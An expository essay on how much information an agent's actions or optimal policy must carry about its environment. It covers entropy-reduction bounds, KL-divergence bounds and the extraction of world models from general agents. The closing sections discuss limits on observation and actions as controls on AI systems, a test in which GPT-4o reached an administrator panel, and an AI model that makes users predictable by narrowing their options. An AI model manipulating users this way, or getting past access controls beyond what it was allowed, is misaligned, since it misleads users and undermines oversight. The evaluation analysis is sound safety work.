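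In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows only that, given some strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible never randomizes. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but an agent that never randomizes may still take the same action in every state. If one button resets a machine whatever state it is in, for example, an agent that always presses the button regulates the machine perfectly and needs no model of it.

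### Reading the entropy theorem backward

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem avoids this problem by subtracting what a blind agent could achieve. We can rearrange it as

I(X;A) ≥ [H(X) − H(Y)] − B,

where B is again the largest drop in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution. If an agent removes more entropy than B, its actions must carry at least the difference in information about the initial state. In the harsher version of the five-bit guessing game, where B is zero, a player who turns every string into 00000 removes 5 bits of entropy. The player's guesses must therefore carry 5 bits about the string, and we can conclude this without knowing how the player got them.

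Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones show why the baseline matters. Earplugs make everything quieter without any information about the sounds around them. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play an inverted copy that cancels it. Noise reduction is therefore evidence of information only when it exceeds what any fixed device could achieve.

The theorem is uninformative when the baseline is too generous. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent has to run an errand. It can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella on a rainy day or without one on a dry day. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time in each kind of weather clearly knows something about the weather.

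The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the outcome has 0.081 bits, so the agent removes 0.919 bits. But an agent that always stays at home always fails, which makes the outcome certain and removes the full 1 bit. The baseline is therefore 1 bit, and the theorem shows only that the agent has at least −0.081 bits of information, which is true of every agent.

Even when the theorem applies, it establishes only a correlation between the agent's actions and the initial state. An agent with a model of the world would presumably have such a correlation, but a thermostat has one too, so the correlation doesn't show that an agent has a model of the world.

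### Hitting a target distribution

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, an agent-foundations group, proved a similar theorem for agents that aim at a particular distribution of outcomes. Let T be the target distribution, and let P(Y|o) be the distribution of outcomes that the agent produces when the hidden variable O has the value o. The agent's loss is the average, over the values of O, of

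D(T‖P(Y|o)).

The loss is zero if the agent hits the target exactly for every value of O. If the target is success, the loss is the average of log₂(1/probability of success).

The theorem compares the agent with a "blurred" copy of itself. In the simplest case, the copy takes each action as often as the agent does overall but ignores O. This is the same blind version that we used earlier to prove a one-for-one rule for KL divergence. If the agent's own loss is zero, then

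loss of the blurred copy ≤ I(A;O).

The proof starts with a fixed value o of O. The agent and its copy choose actions from different distributions, but the environment responds to each action in the same way, so the divergence between their outcomes cannot exceed the divergence between their choices. Averaged over the values of O, the divergence between their choices is I(A;O). Since the agent's outcomes match the target, the average divergence between their outcomes is the copy's loss, which is therefore at most I(A;O).

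If the agent sometimes misses the target, the inequality becomes

loss of the blurred copy − loss of the agent ≤ I(A;O) + correction,

and the correction falls to zero as the agent's loss does.

In the umbrella example, the agent succeeds 99% of the time, so its loss is log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits. Suppose it never stays at home and makes mistakes equally often in both kinds of weather. Its blurred copy then takes an umbrella on a random half of days and succeeds half the time, so the copy's loss is 1 bit. The two losses differ by 0.9855 bits, but the agent's actions carry only 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits about the weather. The inequality therefore needs a correction of at least 0.066 bits to hold.

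We can also draw a conclusion if we know only that an agent succeeds 99% of the time in both kinds of weather. Its loss is then about 0.0145 bits, and the correction here is at most about 0.067 bits. Every blind policy has a loss of at least 1 bit, because it can succeed more often in the rain only by succeeding less often when it is dry. The agent's actions must therefore carry at least 1 − 0.0145 − 0.067 ≈ 0.92 bits about the weather. Staying at home no longer distorts the comparison, because a policy that never succeeds has an infinite loss.

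We could let the blurred copy keep some of the agent's information, such as the season, and blur only the rest. The theorem then limits the information that the agent's actions carry about the weather beyond what the season reveals.

The target can also be a spread of outcomes, and it can depend on the hidden variable. In poker, the best play with a fairly strong hand may be to raise, call or fold, each with a certain probability, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. A measure based on entropy reduction would count this variety as a failure.

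### Finding the best blind policy

To apply this theorem to an agent we have not studied closely, we need the smallest loss a blind policy can achieve. Suppose a server has three possible faults, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and each has its own repair. The best blind policy chooses each repair as often as its fault occurs, just as Kelly's gambler bets on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. Its loss is the entropy of the fault, 1.5 bits. An agent that always chooses the right repair must therefore have at least 1.5 bits of information about the fault.

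The entropy theorem gives a weaker result here. If the only possible faults are the two less common ones, and they are equally likely, a blind agent that always tries the repair for the most common fault is certain to fail, which removes 1 bit of entropy. The baseline is 1 bit, so the theorem shows only that the successful agent has at least 0.5 bits.

When some repairs fix several faults, the best blind policy is harder to find by hand, but a simple algorithm converges to it. It starts with every action equally likely. At each step it multiplies the probability of action a by

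Σ p(o) s(a,o)/S(o),

where s(a,o) is the chance that the action succeeds when the hidden variable is o, and S(o) is the chance that the current policy succeeds. Actions that work where the current policy usually fails gain the most. In the server example, the probability of the most common fault's repair rises from ⅓ to ½ in one step, and the other two fall to ¼, which is already the best policy. In general, after t steps the loss is within (log₂ m)/t bits of the minimum, where m is the number of actions. This is an advantage over the Touchette–Lloyd baseline, which requires a search over every initial distribution.

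In another example, an agent has to say whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, which are equally likely. It can answer "cat", answer "dog" or copy an existing label that is right 99% of the time. The algorithm raises the probability of copying from 33% to 50% after one step, 94% after five and 99.8% after ten. The best blind policy always copies the label and has a loss of 0.0145 bits.

If an agent labels every picture correctly, comparing it with this policy shows only that it has at least 0.0145 bits of information about the picture. But we can learn much more from the agent's behavior than from its success rate alone. If it answers "cat" and "dog" equally often and never copies, its blurred copy would be right half the time, a loss of 1 bit, so the agent must have a full bit of information.

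### Why expected utility needs a different comparison

If we restate the Touchette–Lloyd theorem with expected utility in place of entropy, but the baseline still covers every initial distribution, the information term has no effect. A sighted agent's expected gain in utility is an average over combinations of an initial state and an action, so at least one combination gives a gain at least as large as the average. The baseline covers a blind agent that always starts in that state and takes that action, so it is at least as high as the sighted agent's expected gain, however much the sighted agent observes.

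Entropy is different because it depends on the whole distribution, not on an average over separate cases. A sighted agent can remove entropy by steering different initial states to the same final state, even though each initial state has zero entropy on its own.

We can learn something from expected utility only by comparing agents that face the same distribution. We saw earlier that if utilities lie between 0 and 1, an observation with I nats of information can raise expected utility by at most √(I/2). An agent that outperforms every blind policy by g must therefore have at least 2g² nats. If success in the umbrella example is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent gets 0.99 and the best blind policy gets 0.5, so the agent must have at least 2 × 0.49² = 0.48 nats, or 0.69 bits. This bound is lower than the 0.92 bits we found above, but it shows that the agent is not blind.

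### What an optimal policy reveals about the rules

So far we have inferred what an agent knows about a hidden variable when the rules of the environment are fixed. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider what an agent's behavior reveals about the rules themselves.

In their model, the environment has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. For each state and action, the rules give the probability of moving to every state. An observer who knows nothing about the rules starts with a uniform distribution over all possible rules, and then learns which policy earns the most reward. Harwood and colleagues proved that this provides exactly

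n log₂ m

bits of information about the rules.

For example, suppose there are three states and two actions, a and b. The rules consist of six probability distributions, each of which takes two numbers to specify, so there are 12 unknown numbers. The agent sees which state it is in and has no memory or randomness, so its policy assigns one action to each state. There are 2³ = 8 such policies.

Each of the eight policies is best in exactly one eighth of the possible environments. Suppose always playing a is best in some environment. If we swap the effects of a and b in state 2, the policy that plays b in state 2 and a elsewhere becomes best, because it now produces the results that always playing a did before. Swapping again restores the original environment, and swapping does not change the volume of a set of environments, so the two policies are best in equally large sets. The same argument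 works for any other pair.

Two policies can also tie for best, for example when both actions have the same effect, but this has probability zero under a uniform distribution because the 12 numbers must satisfy an exact equation. Learning which policy is best therefore identifies one of eight equally likely possibilities, which gives 3 bits.

These bits leave most of the rules unknown. Suppose only state 3 gives a reward, and the agent makes a single move from a random starting state. The best action in each state is then the one more likely to lead to state 3, so each of the three bits shows which of two probabilities is larger without giving the value of either. Before learning the policy, the observer expects any action to lead to state 3 with probability ⅓. If the policy chooses a in state 1, the observer's estimate for a there rises to 7/15, or 0.47, and the estimate for b falls to 0.2.

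The total stays at n log₂ m for any rewards that depend only on the state and differ between at least two states. This holds whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed time, average reward, or a sum in which later rewards count for less. One exception is an agent that makes a single move and can only start in certain states, because its choices in the other states don't affect its reward.

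Harwood and colleagues show that the result also holds for non-uniform priors whenever the observer has no reason in advance to favor one action's label over another's. For any other prior, the policy provides at most n log₂ m bits. If the observer in the three-state example were already 90% sure of the best action in each state, and the best actions were independent across states, the policy would provide only 3 × 0.469 = 1.41 bits.

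This information is very different from an observation of the current state. Suppose the best policy is to always play a. An agent that follows it is blind, because its actions carry no information about the current state. Knowing that this policy is best still provides 3 bits about the rules. Those bits could have come from training, evolution or a designer, long before the agent started to act.

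An agent could also follow the best policy by luck. With eight policies, a random choice is right one time in eight. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies, and specifying the best one takes 46.4 bits, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The theorem covers only agents that are exactly optimal, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain.

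### Extracting a model from a general agent

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals far more about the rules. Richens and colleagues studied an agent that is given a goal and tries to achieve it. A goal can have several steps, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and then reaching another state. The researchers proved that if the agent is competent at enough of these goals, anyone who can see what it does for each goal can work out approximately how the environment behaves.

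The method gives the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose pushing a jammed door opens it 30% of the time, and we want to find this number from the agent's behavior. We ask the agent to push the door 100 times, and to commit at the start to opening it either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent commits to "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is near 30, which gives an estimate of about 0.3. This procedure works for every state and action, provided the agent can always return to the same state and try again.

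Let p be the true probability, and let d be the largest number of steps in the goals. Suppose that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table shows this limit for p = 0.3.

| Steps in the longest goals | Limit on error if the agent is optimal | If it is at least half as successful as possible | If it is at least a tenth as successful |
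|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 10,001 | 0.0065 | 0.0092 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.00065 | 0.00092 | 0.0020 |

An agent that does reasonably well at long enough goals compared with the best possible agent must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001 and goals of 101 steps, the error in the model's estimate of that probability can be as large as 0.0045, so an optimal agent need not know that the event ever happens.

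Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. An environment of this size has up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and a general enough agent reveals all of them to any desired precision. By comparison, the best policy for a single reward function provides 46.4 bits.

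Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals it can achieve in one step, its policy sets no useful limits on the transition probabilities. This is compatible with the result of Harwood and colleagues, even though their theorem also covers some one-step agents. An observer with a uniform prior gains one bit of information from learning that action a is more likely than action b to lead to state 3, but the probability for a could still be almost anything between 0 and 1.

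### Memory and average performance

The theorem about general agents assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not randomize. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions and shows that somewhat less general agents must also contain a world model. Acting at random therefore does not free an agent from having to learn about its environment.

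Nayebi also allows for agents that perform well only on average. The proofs turn each prediction into a bet. The agent bets on whether an event will happen after a certain sequence of actions, and its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time, it wins with probability

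0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The best possible chance is 0.9, so the regret is 1 − 0.82/0.9 = 0.089. Low regret therefore means the agent rarely bets on the wrong side when one side is clearly better.

This implies that some agents need memory. Suppose two histories lead to the same current observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way, so on average it wins half the time and its regret is 0.444. An agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

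Even perfect bets reveal only part of what the agent predicts. An agent should make the same bet whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. To tell these apart, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. If an optimal agent compares the event with ten lotteries whose chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, we can find the event's probability to within 5 percentage points.

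All of these results depend on which tasks the agent has to perform. Nayebi points out that no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between situations that its tasks never test. The results show that an agent's behavior contains enough information to reconstruct the rules, but they don't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

### Inferences about capable systems

A system can have very large effects without observing many bits. An agent that gets a million-bit message through a lock needs to see only a 50-bit password, because the million bits come from its goal. To infer how much a system observed, we need to know how well it would do without its observations. If it always succeeds, and the same actions taken blindly would succeed with probability r, its actions must carry at least log₂(1/r) bits about the hidden variable. This gives 50 bits for the password and 1 bit for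 a choice between two doors, however large the prize behind the right door.

If we know only the capacities, we can infer the minimum number of fair bits an agent observed from the earlier result that each one can roughly double its capacity. A system with a capacity of a million bits and a blind capacity of 1 bit must have observed at least 20 fair bits. This minimum grows only with the logarithm of the system's capacity, so a system with a thousand times the capacity need only have observed about 10 more bits.

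The policy of a system that observes few bits may still contain a great deal of information about the rules from its training, as the best policies in the three-state example do. A short observation may be all the system needs to use that information.

Accurate prediction is also weak evidence that a system has learned about the world. *Prediction and Empowerment* describes an agent that predicts a variable perfectly by overwriting it first, which requires no information about the original value. An AI assistant could make a user's answers easy to predict by offering only a narrow set of options, without learning what the user wants. We can infer knowledge from prediction only if the system could not have caused the result itself.

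Limiting what a system observes does not necessarily limit its effects. A filter that lets through only 50 bits is of little use if those bits are a password. Narrow inputs do limit what observation can add in some environments. For example, if an agent has no control when blind, observing n fair bits gives it at most n bits of capacity. Limiting the system's actions is more reliable. If it can only answer yes or no, its capacity is at most 1 bit per answer, whatever it observes. Even one bit of control can be dangerous, though, if one of the answers leads to a disaster.

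For the same reason, a test can understate what a system could do if it had one more piece of information. In the shopping-site experiment described earlier, GPT-4o usually got into the administrator's panel when it had memory of its previous step. A test without that memory would have suggested that it couldn't get in.

We can put an upper limit on the error if we know how much information the test left out. Suppose a system has a capacity of 10 bits without a certain observation. If the observation is one fair bit, the capacity with it is at most 22 bits. For five fair bits the limit is about 326 bits, and for 20 it is more than 10 million. These limits assume that the system has the same actions in both cases and that its capacity in the test was the highest it could achieve without the observation. When the missing information might be a password or a key, it is safer to give the system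 that information and rerun the test.

Poor performance is weak evidence of ignorance. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate model of its environment may still plan badly, in which case their method would miss much of what it knows. They suggest using models extracted from capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe, especially in environments that people do not understand well. These models would become more accurate as the agents got better at long tasks. But such checks would require a version of the method that works for much larger environments than the one they tested.

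Changing an agent's available actions can also help show what it knows. Suppose an agent reliably solves a Rubik's cube, and we stop it from turning one face clockwise. An agent that understands the cube can turn that face counterclockwise three times instead, which has the same effect. If the agent gets stuck, it knew less about the cube than its earlier success suggested.
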